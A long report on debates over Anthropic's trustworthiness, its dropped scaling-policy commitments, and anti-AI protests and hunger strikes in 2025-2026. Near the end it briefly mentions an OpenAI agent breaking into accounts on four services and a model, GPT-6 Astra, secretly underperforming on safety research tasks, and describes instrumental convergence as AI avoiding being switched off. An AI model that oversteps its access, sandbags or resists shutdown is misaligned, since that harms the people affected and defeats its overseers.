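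Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who joined Anthropic in 2021, disagreed for more personal reasons. He has worked on the alignment team and in other roles, and considers even the non-safety jobs a great way to contribute. He keeps a written list of things that would make him quit, such as a severe or wilful violation of the RSP. He thought Ellen's essay was one-sided and that Hao was not a reliable source on Anthropic. He also reported that most people he talked to, including MIRI employees, thought the situation would be worse if Anthropic had never existed. Someone who worked at MIRI asked him to write "some" MIRI employees, since they disagree about many things, but did not deny that some think so.

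### Lobbying, the board and severance agreements

Samin published his full case in late November 2025. He argued that Anthropic was untrustworthy and addressed much of the essay to its employees, asking those who worked on capabilities to consider stopping or to press for better governance.

Much of the case concerns the law. In July 2023 Amodei told the US Senate that developers should have to test and audit their models during training and meet certain standards before releasing them. Two years later, while arguing against a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, he wrote that state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome". Samin pointed out that this standard would have ruled out SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, even with every change that Anthropic had asked for.

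Samin counted nine such changes and found that legislators made five in full and three in part. Anthropic still did not formally endorse the bill. The governor's staff sort letters by subject line, and the subject line of Amodei's hesitant letter did not state support. Samin thought this let Anthropic tell its investor Amazon that it hadn't supported the bill and tell its own employees that it had.

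Samin also accused Jack Clark of lying about New York's RAISE Act. Clark had warned that the bill's fines were a real risk to smaller companies, although it covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. The warning was a lie only if Clark knew about that threshold. Samin's evidence is better here than on most points because anybody can compare Clark's statement with the bill. Samin's claim that Clark privately urged a congressman to override state AI laws is much harder to check. One reader asked whether the congressman already had that plan when they spoke.

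A commenter defending Anthropic rejected the charges that it had tried to kill SB 1047 and that only pressure from its own staff had made it behave better than its rivals. The commenter said it was complicated whether Anthropic had watered the bill down. In this account, Anthropic had moved a strong bill that could not pass towards a weaker one that could, and the governor vetoed the weaker bill anyway.

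None of this shows that Anthropic weakened the law more than its rivals did, and Samin says the rivals lobbied much more dishonestly. To show that Anthropic's reputation made the difference, he would need to identify people who gave up on a bill because the objection came from Anthropic. He says its opposition made certain organisations connected with effective altruism less willing to spend resources on SB 1047, but he doesn't name them. On the other side, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, credits company safety policies with providing a foundation for California's later law SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. If so, Anthropic has helped to produce some regulation and to weaken some, and nobody has shown which effect was larger.

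Samin also criticized the oversight of Anthropic's leaders. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake, can choose a majority of the board. Samin was dismayed that the Trust had appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, who had shown no particular interest in catastrophic risk. He also suspected that directors appointed by the Trust might be unable to dismiss the chief executive. Whether they can depends on an agreement with investors that Anthropic has not published.

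In a thread about Ellen's essay, someone had already told Hatfield-Dodds that the Trust had only formal power and that, in practice, Anthropic's leaders had a good deal of control over appointments. He replied that all five board seats were full and that it was fine to take a few months to find the right person.

The charge about severance agreements is the best documented. Anthropic had asked some departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise itself. It dropped the practice in July 2024, two months after OpenAI's similar agreements became a scandal, and only after Habryka had said publicly that Anthropic had them too. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, apologised. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that some earlier agreements had been unclear on the point. Habryka called that last claim a straightforward lie,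 because the agreements he knew about plainly forbade disclosure. Neel Nanda confirmed that his own agreement was very explicit, and said that Anthropic had since released him from it.

The agreements that some former Anthropic employees made to keep quiet matter more than the small number of people involved would suggest. Outsiders judge how careful a company is partly by what its former employees say, and they could not know which of Anthropic's had made such an agreement.

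Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who still held shares in the company, thought Samin was trying to lower trust in Anthropic when he should have been trying to work out what was going on there. Ngo wanted to know whether Samin meant that Anthropic was untrustworthy compared with other AI companies, with companies in general, or with some ideal. He advised people to treat the essay as a useful collection of links. Samin answered that a fair description of something complicated can still be simple. But he removed one quotation he had attributed to an Anthropic employee after learning that it was another person's recollection of a conversation.

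Another commenter, who had once worked at MIRI, took a position that fits neither side. This person thought Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour when they suggested that they would not push the frontier, but that it was probably good that they had pushed it. The commenter worried more that the leaders were much less concerned about misaligned AI than they should be, and might go ahead with a more powerful model when the evidence was ambiguous, a mistake they could make in complete sincerity.

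### The promise Anthropic dropped

Samin had predicted that Anthropic would drop its promises if keeping them meant falling behind. Version 3.0 of the RSP, issued on February 24, 2026, abandoned many of the policy's earlier commitments, including the one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic did not think blindly following the rule would make the world safer, because its competitors would carry on.

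The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it plans to do itself. It adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular risk reports with rules for outside reviewers, and an appendix of commitments relating to competitors. Anthropic said it was keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. By July it had revised the policy four more times.

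Holden Karnofsky, who now worked at Anthropic, had argued for the change and defended it the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, speaking for himself. He expected people to be upset that Anthropic was no longer binding itself in advance. But he said Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned specifically that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He admitted that it had been easy to get a different impression. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, now considers specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

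Karnofsky also addressed several objections, including that Anthropic was announcing it would be the first to defect from any voluntary pause, that regulators would take companies' promises less seriously, and that Anthropic could have waited until the last possible moment.

Karnofsky is right that the written policy had always allowed revisions. But outsiders had also relied on what employees told them. One reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* had talked to many Anthropic employees about the older argument over whether the company had promised not to advance the frontier. In almost every conversation, they had said that the RSP, by contrast, was an explicit commitment and that the reader should absolutely hold Anthropic to it. Another reader cited Karnofsky's own report on AI policy, which had "If-Then Commitments" in its title. So Anthropic did not violate its written policy by changing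 it, but it broke a promise that its employees had made on its behalf, apparently in good faith.

Some critics were bothered less by Anthropic's broken promise than by its excuse. One had expected the company to weaken its commitments eventually, but was saddened that Karnofsky seemed to describe competition as something nobody could change, when Anthropic could be asking governments to change it. The critic argued that if Anthropic thought a pause was undesirable, it should say so and stop lamenting the incentives.

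Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the Responsible Scaling Policy, and asked people to notice how often his cynicism turned out to be right. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said they would love to give him credit but could not find where he had called the policy empty beforehand. Soares had come fairly close to calling it empty in 2023 with his remark about lip service, though he also welcomed its conditions for a pause.

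The RSP is the most persuasive evidence for the harsher view. For more than two years it was the main reason people gave for treating Anthropic as different. It helped recruit employees, and supporters cited it when they argued against an immediate halt. Anthropic dropped the commitment when it became burdensome, after people had spent years working for or defending the company because of it. A company that never made such a promise could not have misled anyone in this way.

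### Bensinger's test of candour

The longest public argument about Anthropic between a member of MIRI's staff and its critics took place on X and LessWrong in spring 2026. The staff member, Bensinger, was writing for himself, not for MIRI. He had said he was only about 55 percent confident that effective altruism had reduced the overall risk from AI, and someone asked him what harm it had done.

Bensinger answered that effective altruists had supplied early money and staff to two of the leading AI companies. He then described views he attributed to Amodei and a group around Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky co-founded. In his description, these people expect vastly superhuman AI soon but think a good scientist should not speculate about dangers nobody can yet observe. They assume alignment is under control until somebody proves it isn't, and that governments cannot cooperate until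 somebody proves they can. He said they also play down their fears to build influence for later. He argued that no mature branch of engineering would let a builder go ahead just because nobody had proved the building would collapse.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a pause in theory, disagreed with nearly all of this. He pointed out that Karnofsky had put the chance of doom at 50 percent and called the situation terrifying. Amodei had given a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and said he wished there were five to ten more years before AGI. Alexander thought both men had been open about their fears but did not share MIRI's view that every strategy except a pause was hopeless.

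Alexander also thought that if MIRI had got its way, Anthropic would never have existed, no cautious people would have joined the other companies, and the race would be between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, with hardly any alignment research at any of them. The world would have gained a couple of years, but he thought them worthless because people would have recognised the danger that much later. He added that MIRI itself had introduced DeepMind to its funders and got Altman and Musk interested in AI. He felt like a chump for cooperating with people who spent their energy "knifing other safety advocates" while Altman carried on building AGI.

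In reply, Bensinger proposed a different test of honesty. Since anybody can find a frightening quotation from Amodei by looking for one, he asked what someone who knew nothing about the subject would learn from Anthropic's average statement, weighted by how prominently the company displays it. He thought such a person would conclude that Anthropic was a normal company that took its responsibilities seriously. Its front page carried no urgent warning and did not ask readers to write to their congressman, and Amodei had given his 25 percent figure on stage because someone asked him for it.

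Nobody seems to have run the test, but someone could, by sampling Anthropic's statements, weighting them by readership and asking strangers what they had learned. This would be fairer than collecting quotations, and the result might well match Bensinger's prediction, though it would not by itself show that Anthropic's rivals do any better. Bensinger accepts that Anthropic is more candid than OpenAI but thinks this is the wrong comparison. He argued that building a product that endangers everyone in the world is by default an incredibly evil thing to do, and that anyone who tries to justify it must, among many other things, raise the loudest possible alarm.

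He also accused Anthropic of lying to the public by presenting the RSP as binding, of lying to investors about not speeding up progress, and of pursuing recursive self-improvement in a way that might shorten the world's remaining time by years. He said Amodei had been the earliest and loudest of the AI chief executives in calling for a race against China and in dismissing any chance of an agreement with it. Alexander had quoted Amodei's reason, which was that a mutual slowdown with a geopolitical adversary was very hard to enforce. Amodei had said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the question would be between him and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and he was confident that the two of them could work it out.

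Bensinger's word "lying" goes further than his evidence. Anthropic abandoned the pause commitment and advanced the frontier, but it could have done both because it changed its mind. The charge about China bears more directly on whether Anthropic is worse than its rivals, and it does not depend on anybody's intentions. Officials have more reason to believe that an international agreement is unrealistic when the head of a company known for caution says so than when Altman does.

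Bensinger wrote that Anthropic "may or may not be slightly better than OpenAI", and that OpenAI might or might not be slightly better than DeepMind. He based this uncertainty on MIRI's experience in OpenAI's early days. When MIRI privately expressed doubts about OpenAI, people told it that supporting Altman and Musk was crucial because Hassabis was untrustworthy. Bensinger concluded that the people making such judgments could not tell a marginally better company from one good enough to succeed.

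### What each side conceded

Shlegeris said Bensinger barely knew the people at Open Philanthropy and should be ashamed of misrepresenting them, but he thought some of the description fit Amodei reasonably well. He believed Amodei's honest estimate of the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI was under 5 percent, and he called Amodei's position on AI takeover indefensible. That estimate is compatible with the 25 percent figure, since Amodei also worries about things like permanent dictatorship, but it makes the figure a poor defence against MIRI's complaint. Shlegeris also thought Alexander had blamed MIRI unfairly, because it spends very little effort attacking other people who work on safety.

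Bensinger apologised for sounding harsher about effective altruism than he intended. He admitted causing confusion by mixing Amodei's current views with habits common in the movement, and by putting sarcasm into the summary. He accepted that many past and present Open Philanthropy staff had reasonable views, and that he did not know how to divide the blame between them and others, including MIRI. He also agreed that he had been glib in saying that governments readily ban things, but he did not withdraw any of his charges against Anthropic.

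Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists and narrowed his complaint to a few individuals and PauseAI. He accepted most of what Shlegeris said about Amodei, but still thought having Amodei in charge of a leading company was better than he had expected. He saw Amodei as something between a friend and a negotiating partner, who might become a full ally if events proved the pessimists right, or a real enemy if they alienated him first. Bensinger replied that he could not see what harm he was doing. He asked whether one of Olah's researchers would become depressed and stop working unless MIRI agreed that Anthropic was the good company.

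### "The Adolescence of Technology"

Both men cited Amodei's January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" as evidence. Amodei described it as a possibly futile attempt to jolt people awake, wrote that it would be absurd to shrug at the dangers, and criticised American policymakers who denied that any existed. Alexander gave him a lot of credit for this, although he found parts of the essay oddly inconsistent.

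Bensinger objected to the opening of Amodei's essay, which criticises people who think that disaster is close to inevitable, calls some of their thinking "quasi-religious", and warns that pessimism about alignment can be self-fulfilling. Bensinger took this as an attack on Yudkowsky and Soares and said that it got their argument wrong, which readers could easily have checked if Amodei had named them. He also thought that Amodei's own pessimism about an agreement with China was a much clearer example of a belief that could make itself true. Critch had made much the same point to Yudkowsky in 2021, when Yudkowsky thought that coordination was hopeless.

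Bensinger also relied on Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher who has collaborated with Anthropic. Greenblatt thought the essay strongly implied that Anthropic "has this covered", meaning that it could build powerful AI without unreasonable risk if it had a small lead and used it to be careful. He did not believe this, and he expected that many of Anthropic's safety staff did not either. He also thought a reader skimming the essay might miss that Amodei was talking about a substantial chance of most people dying. Greenblatt's criticism is harder for Anthropic to dismiss than MIRI's, because it doesn't depend on alignment being nearly impossible.

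### The company most likely to kill everyone

By November 2026 some people no longer called Anthropic the least bad option. Adler, who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which writes safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers think it is the company most likely to kill everyone. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had sought to create a race to the top and remained true to its vision.

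The researchers Adler described singled out Anthropic, so they cannot think that all the companies are equally dangerous, but he did not say why they chose it. They may think Anthropic is likely to build superintelligence first, in which case they could rate it the most dangerous company and still consider it the most careful. Or they may think its reputation lets it take risks that people would stop another company from taking, which is Ellen's and Samin's argument, though it goes further than either of them did.

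## Protests at Anthropic's offices, 2025–2026

While Ellen and Samin argued against Anthropic in writing, a few activists sat outside its front door. Between September 2025 and December 2026, protesters held two hunger strikes, a march and a rally at the company's San Francisco headquarters, none with more than about 200 people. These events were small, but their organisers had to choose which company to target and what to demand, so the protests are useful evidence of how the pause movement distinguished between AI companies.

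### Two hunger strikes in September 2025

Guido Reichstadter, a father of two and a co-founder of StopAI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in early September 2025. He had previously fasted for two weeks over climate change. He had also spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision on abortion, according to Wilkins in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*.

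In a statement on LessWrong, Reichstadter called on Anthropic's management, directors and employees to stop immediately, repair the harm they had already caused, and do everything in their power to end the race to more powerful AI. He did not make this conditional on what other companies did. On the first day he left a letter for Amodei with the lobby security guard, asking for a meeting, and he told The San Francisco Standard (2025) that he would continue until Amodei agreed to one. In an interview for Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* on the ninth day, he had said of the meeting that if Amodei would not stop, Amodei owed him an explanation "to my face".

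Anthropic had made no public response by the middle of the month. Davis (2026) recalls in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that Reichstadter ended his fast after 30 days. Reichstadter doesn't seem to have got the meeting or the explanation.

By then, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, had begun and ended his own fast outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. In his announcement, *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (2025), dated September 6 on LessWrong, he says he is there to support Reichstadter. Denys Sheremet joined the protest against DeepMind, and he and Reichstadter encouraged each other by video call.

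Trazzi's demand was much narrower than Reichstadter's. He asked Demis Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Hassabis could have promised this conditional pause without giving up anything until the others had promised it too.

Samin, who published his long attack on Anthropic two months later, thought both strikes were a mistake. He wrote that hunger strikes can be very powerful when the demand is just, the strategy is wise, the strikers have supporters, and the target must either give in or look like a villain. He did not think AI companies would give in to a few outsiders. Trazzi replied that this objection mostly applied to Reichstadter's strike, and that he had never presented Hassabis as a villain. Samin agreed about Reichstadter but said that a hunger strike is the wrong tactic for anyone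 who doesn't want the public to see its target as a villain.

He also doubted that the promise would do more than show where DeepMind stood, because he thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that all the other companies would agree to halt unless the American government told them to. He suggested asking companies to call on the government to stop everyone. A company can do this alone and immediately, and it might help even if no rival joined in, which makes it a better request than either striker's.

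Trazzi said at the time that he was fairly confident his strike would do more good than harm. In January 2026 he answered Samin with a 22-minute documentary, *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, and listed the protest's achievements as coverage by The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, and support from employees inside DeepMind. The coverage is public, but he is the only source for the employees' support. Neither he nor Reichstadter got what he had asked for.

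### Was Anthropic the wrong company?

Reichstadter had chosen the company that most people in AI safety considered the most careful. Under his statement on LessWrong, one of his defenders agreed that it was, and that protesting against the most reckless companies made more sense at first glance, but gave several reasons why Anthropic might be the better target.

Some of these reasons were practical. Members of StopAI had already chained themselves to OpenAI's doors and got into trouble for it, so OpenAI would probably have removed a hunger striker sooner. Reichstadter also had a better chance of meeting Anthropic's leaders than OpenAI's. And a protest that began at Anthropic could spread to other companies.

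The defender's other reasons were about the people who worked at Anthropic. Many employees cared about safety, so a starving man at the entrance would start arguments inside the building that he would not start elsewhere, especially if security guards removed him. The defender believed that employees like these and Amazon had been the two main pressures on Anthropic over SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Amodei had also said he had done more than any other chief executive to warn the public about AI, so he would look inconsistent if his company harmed somebody who was repeating the warning.

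The protest spread within days, as predicted, when Trazzi began his fast. The prediction about a meeting seems to have been wrong. Nobody has published evidence on whether the strike started arguments among Anthropic's staff.

Nearly all of these reasons depend on Anthropic being better than its rivals. On this view, Reichstadter was right to sit there because the people inside might listen, and his presence did not mean he thought they were the worst offenders. But passers-by could hardly have known this, and would naturally assume that a company with a man on hunger strike outside had done something worse than the others.

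Another participant liked these points and added that people could speak more openly in public about where Anthropic and other companies had fallen short of their commitments, the law, or their communities' expectations. This is closer to a complaint against Anthropic itself, and by 2026 protesters were writing that kind of complaint on their signs.

### The march of March 2026

On Saturday, March 21, 2026, Trazzi put the conditional demand to several companies. Protesters from Stop the AI Race, a group he helped to organise, gathered outside Anthropic and then marched to OpenAI and xAI. Futurism reported nearly 200 protesters, including members of PauseAI and of QuitGPT, a campaign against ChatGPT, while Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported only "dozens". Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, which may well be true if the higher count is right.

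The marchers wanted the leaders of each company to commit publicly to a conditional pause. Trazzi's reason was that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself could drive humanity extinct, and he pointed out that the companies' own leaders said the risk was real. Futurism described the protest more loosely as a call for a complete stop to AI development, but a company that agreed to a conditional pause could have continued training models until the condition was met.

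Less than four weeks earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause, saying its competitors would carry on. The demand for a conditional pause addresses this defence. If Anthropic builds powerful models only because others would build them anyway, it loses very little by promising to stop when the others do. A company that refuses must have another reason for continuing, such as doubting that it could check whether its rivals had stopped, and it ought to explain that reason. The same applies to OpenAI and xAI, so the demand was fair to all three. Futurism and Republic World reported no reply from any of them.

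### The day Anthropic went public

The largest protest aimed mainly at Anthropic took place on November 19, 2026, the day its shares began trading. The protesters drew much of their material from Anthropic's own statements. Anthropic had warned investors in its paperwork that advanced AI systems could act on their own and "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). According to Davis, Anthropic had also disclosed that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement (RSI).

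The Ban RSI campaign organised the rally in a couple of days. In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong and writes there as Raemon, described the rally's main demand as a government ban on RSI, a voluntary halt by the companies, or both. This is less than MIRI wants, because a company could in principle obey such a ban and still train bigger models by ordinary means. But companies increasingly rely on their own models to do AI research, so a strict ban would affect how all of them work.

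Pho and KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) both put the turnout at more than 100. AFP's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) reported around a hundred people in the rain. The turnout was below the higher estimate for the march in March, though the organisers had much less time to prepare.

The speakers included Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Coxon had accused the leaders of AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, wanted governments to forbid companies to develop a technology that the companies themselves said would greatly endanger everyone.

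Around noon, dozens of people sat or stood in the building's doorway, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Private security guards could not persuade them to leave, and at about 2:30 the police arrested four of them, including Reichstadter. A police lieutenant said the four would get a ticket and a court date and then be released. By then most of the crowd had left, and those who remained chanted "Stop AI!" as officers dragged one of the four away.

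StopAI, rather than Ban RSI, appears to have carried out the blockade. Blocking doors is its usual method, its members stayed afterwards to walk around the building with signs, and its co-founder was among those arrested. The news reports do not give the affiliations of the other three. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who helped block the entrance, told reporters that Anthropic was the company "closest to achieving recursive self-improvement" and that this was already out of control. She called the building a crime scene.

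### The protest in New York

Earlier that day, another group demonstrated outside the Nasdaq exchange in Times Square while Amodei and his colleagues attended the opening bell. KQED described the protests in both cities as being about AI risk, but most of the New York protesters had other concerns. Their organisations included Climate Defiance, the AIDS activist group ACT UP, the city's Democratic Socialists, and New York Communities for Change. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix 2026) reports complaints about pensions, the climate, hospitals that replaced staff with AI, and government surveillance.

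James Inniss of New York Communities for Change said Anthropic was a threat "not Terminator-Skynet-style, even though that might be true, but pension fund-style". He thought AI was a worse bubble than the 2008 housing market. Stop Funding Billionaires argued that early investors could sell their shares while slower index funds left workers' retirement savings exposed to the losses (Wilkins 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*). Protesters also objected to the American military's use of Claude in the war against Iran. Police arrested at least four people who tried to block the front door.

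The New York organisers also demanded that companies "freeze reckless AI development", and some of their signs would have suited the rally in San Francisco. The MIRI staff who drafted a treaty in 2025 had foreseen allies like these. But the two crowds had a basic disagreement about how well AI will work. People who think AI is a bubble expect it to disappoint its investors, while Ban RSI's supporters fear that it will work far too well. Both groups could support the same law for a while, but a crash in AI shares would probably satisfy the bubble critics much more.

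Among the New York protesters, Bryce Rogers of Resisting Automated Disempowerment had views closest to those of the San Francisco protesters. He objected to Anthropic selling shares when people knew so little about the risks of its technology. He had read a recent report on the company by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it left him with more questions than answers.

None of the New York protesters Hendrix and Wilkins quoted compared Anthropic with OpenAI. The protesters had come to Nasdaq because Anthropic was selling shares that day, so their choice of target shows little about which AI company they thought was worst.

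### Elliot Callender's eight conditions

Four days after the rally, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He had demonstrated against both Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in the year. He called on Anthropic to "stop doing RSI", but said he would end the strike if any one of eight conditions was met. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists all eight.

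Anthropic could meet two of the conditions itself. It could halt all its AI research, development and training and spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty between two countries. Or it could label everything it sells with a notice titled "AI might kill everyone". The notice would explain how long researchers have discussed human extinction and describe instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. It would also point readers to an incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into accounts on four services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

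Governments could meet two more of his conditions for stopping, one by ratifying a treaty to stop AI development and the other by using executive powers in California or Washington to halt RSI within the country. The remaining four had little to do with Anthropic. Callender would stop if he found a better use for his time, such as research on improving human cognition, or if somebody produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions. He would also stop if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours or his health fell below limits he had set in advance.

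This list is odd, but it is more careful than Reichstadter's open-ended demand for a meeting. While he was still strong enough to judge, Callender wrote down when he would give up, and Anthropic could have granted one of his demands in an afternoon. The warning he demanded would repeat, more bluntly, what the company had just told its investors. The demand for lobbying money resembles what Samin had suggested to Trazzi a year earlier, since it would have Anthropic press governments to stop everyone.

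Sky Parker joined Callender on the second day, planning to fast for four days. On Thanksgiving, several others sat down with him at a table of empty plates. Callender said that he might fast for 40 days or more, and that if Anthropic agreed to the warning he would take the same demand to OpenAI. Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment. Callender was on his tenth day without food on December 2, when *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described a gap between the movement's urgency and its openness to drastic measures.

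### How friendly should a protest be?

People at the November rally disagreed about how to treat Anthropic, and especially its employees. Arnold wrote much of his announcement for those employees. He said he had tried for years to deal with the company on its merits, not as a stereotype. He thought Amodei had real convictions and was clearly willing to stand up for some important principles. In his view, Amodei sincerely believed the risk of losing control of AI was real but manageable, and was more afraid that people would misuse AI or use it to seize power.

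Arnold had gathered from some employees that Anthropic did not plan to align a vast superintelligence. It meant to race to the strongest AI it could still align, stop there, and use that system to put the world in a better position. He did not think this was certain to fail, but he thought Anthropic greatly underestimated the difficulty of alignment and overestimated its ability to recognize when it had reached that limit and stop in time. Startup founders tend to believe too much in their plans. This usually does little harm, because a company that misses its target may still achieve something valuable, but he thought a mistake of that size was unacceptable here.

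Arnold knew that employees resented being told they thought alignment was easy, because they worked hard on it and made real sacrifices for safety. He answered that a problem can be hard without making a company's strategy hopeless, but that alignment was hard enough to make it hopeless. He argued that employees therefore needed a very strong reason to do their ordinary jobs. Without one, he thought, they should spend all their time arguing with their leaders or asking politicians for laws that would stop Anthropic, OpenAI and everyone else from pursuing RSI.

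He admitted it was not entirely obvious that the time for this had come, and promised to argue the point later. He also complained that Anthropic was wasting the political influence it had gained by steering towards weak regulation, when its political choices over the previous few months could have justified its whole strategy.

Karthik Tadepalli attended the same rally. In *The pro-Anthropic protest* (2026), posted two days later, he praised the turnout and the single clear message but found the event "way too friendly to Anthropic". Some signs had predictable slogans, such as "freeze AI now". Others were insider jokes, including a question about what METR had seen and the line "hold swarm help peer ban RSI", which probably meant nothing to most people walking past. Another sign, directed at the company, read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier."

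Tadepalli argued that signs like these treat Anthropic as an ally who needs a scolding. One speaker ended by shouting "shut it down!" and the crowd cheered, but the speaker then returned to the microphone to explain that this meant only RSI. Tadepalli thought a reporter watching this would see a family squabble and conclude that the matter couldn't be urgent.

He found the explanation in Michel Justen's report on the rally, *Anthropic is running out of friends*. It quoted a man named Hu, who said of Anthropic's staff that "we actually like these people" and praised the moral character of many of them. Hu added that plenty of well-meaning people had done great damage through naivety or motivated reasoning. Tadepalli understood the affection but didn't think that having a friend at Anthropic made the company a friend.

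He had helped to organise a strike by graduate students at the University of California in 2022. Nearly every student he spoke to wanted to protest against the university, but most liked their advisers and worried about hurting them. The organisers did not tone down the message, but they explained that the strike was not personal, and every professor he talked to understood. He expected Anthropic employees who shared the protesters' fears to be just as understanding.

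The comparison is useful but inexact, because a professor could sympathise with the strike and go on working as before, while Arnold wants Anthropic's employees to give up most of their ordinary work, in the same month that the company's shares made many of them rich. Tadepalli allowed that the organisers might have thought about this more than he had, and that it might be best to combine a harsh message for regulators with an earnest one for employees.

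Both of them could find support in a report by the writer Jasmine Sun, published in The New York Times the day before the rally. Sun reported that some Anthropic employees had begun to ask whether the company should stop training better models even if OpenAI would not. Amodei rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists. Tadepalli quoted this as proof that Anthropic was not on the protesters' side. But it also suggests that outside criticism was reaching the staff and that Amodei thought it needed an answer, which is a reason to keep speaking to the staff in terms they recognise.

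StopAI opposes the whole project, so its members had no reason to correct a speaker who shouted "shut it down". Protesters who block a doorway are also treating employees as part of the problem.

### What the choice of company shows

The protesters made much the same demand of every developer. Stop the AI Race took the same request to three companies in one day, Ban RSI wants a law that would bind all developers, and Callender intends to go on to OpenAI. In 2025, Reichstadter came closest to asking Anthropic to stop on its own, but he also wanted the whole race to end. Trazzi was making a demand of DeepMind that same month.

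The choice of target is less clearly a sign of blame. The best argument for sitting outside Anthropic in 2025 was that its people were more likely to listen. The accusation on the sign about pushing the frontier fits Anthropic better than its rivals, because Anthropic had left people with the impression that it would hold back. On the day of the rally, Soares made a similar complaint in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), judging the company by its leaders' own account of the danger. People who make this complaint expected more of Anthropic than of OpenAI, and they may be angrier with it while still thinking that it behaves better.

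A few protesters singled out Anthropic as especially dangerous. Thomas Sorgen wanted to stop the company because she thought it was closest to RSI. Arnold had the impression that OpenAI would be less committed to RSI if Anthropic were less committed to it, and that Anthropic's recklessness was therefore spreading to its main rival. Neither offered much evidence, and the rally would have been held at Anthropic that day regardless of their views, because of the share sale.

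The only commenter on Arnold's post thought Arnold would struggle to persuade outsiders without evidence that Claude itself was misaligned. The commenter argued that a politician or a Chinese researcher would see OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had secretly underperformed on safety research tasks, as the alarming model. Callender had the same difficulty. He wanted to print an example of out-of-control AI on Anthropic's products, and he chose one from OpenAI.

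## Responses to Anthropic's calls for slower development in 2026

Anthropic had been talking about slowing AI down for more than five months when protesters gathered outside the company on the day of its share sale. In June it said only that the world should be able to slow down, but by the end of November it had postponed training its next model. Its critics disagreed about whether it was coming to share their view or only adopting their language.

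### The option to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic published "When AI builds itself", a post about AI systems that improve other AI systems. The company wrote that this could increase the risk of people losing control of AI, and that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. News outlets around the world reported that Anthropic wanted a global pause.

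ControlAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, objected a week later in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, arguing mainly that wanting the option to stop is different from wanting to stop. When Anderson Cooper asked Clark on CNN whether Anthropic would like the industry to slow down or pause, Clark answered that it had built amazingly powerful technology and that "we're going to keep building it".

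ControlAI thought the vagueness was deliberate. It argued that Anthropic expresses enough concern to satisfy worried employees and politicians, and enough ambition to satisfy investors, without committing to anything that would disappoint either group. ControlAI compared this with the way oil and tobacco companies once talked about leaded petrol and cigarettes. It advised readers to ignore hedged statements and look at the unhedged ones, such as Anthropic's statement that it intends to pursue recursive self-improvement.

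ControlAI was right about what the post said, but its claim about motive is weaker, because a company whose staff disagreed about a pause would also publish something hedged. ControlAI added that Anthropic was copying OpenAI, as one would expect given that all of Anthropic's co-founders had worked there. But they left partly because they distrusted OpenAI's leaders, so their history could as easily support the opposite conclusion. Still, this is one of the few cases where a critic says outright that Anthropic and OpenAI behave in the same way, and not just that both should stop.

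Two years earlier, Amodei had called pausing AI the "most extreme" version of an extreme position. In the article, ControlAI also predicted that he would say such things less often but that the company's actions would change little.

A month later, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei, Clark and Olah signed, as did Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. Eight of the twenty names at the top of the list are from Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division also signed.

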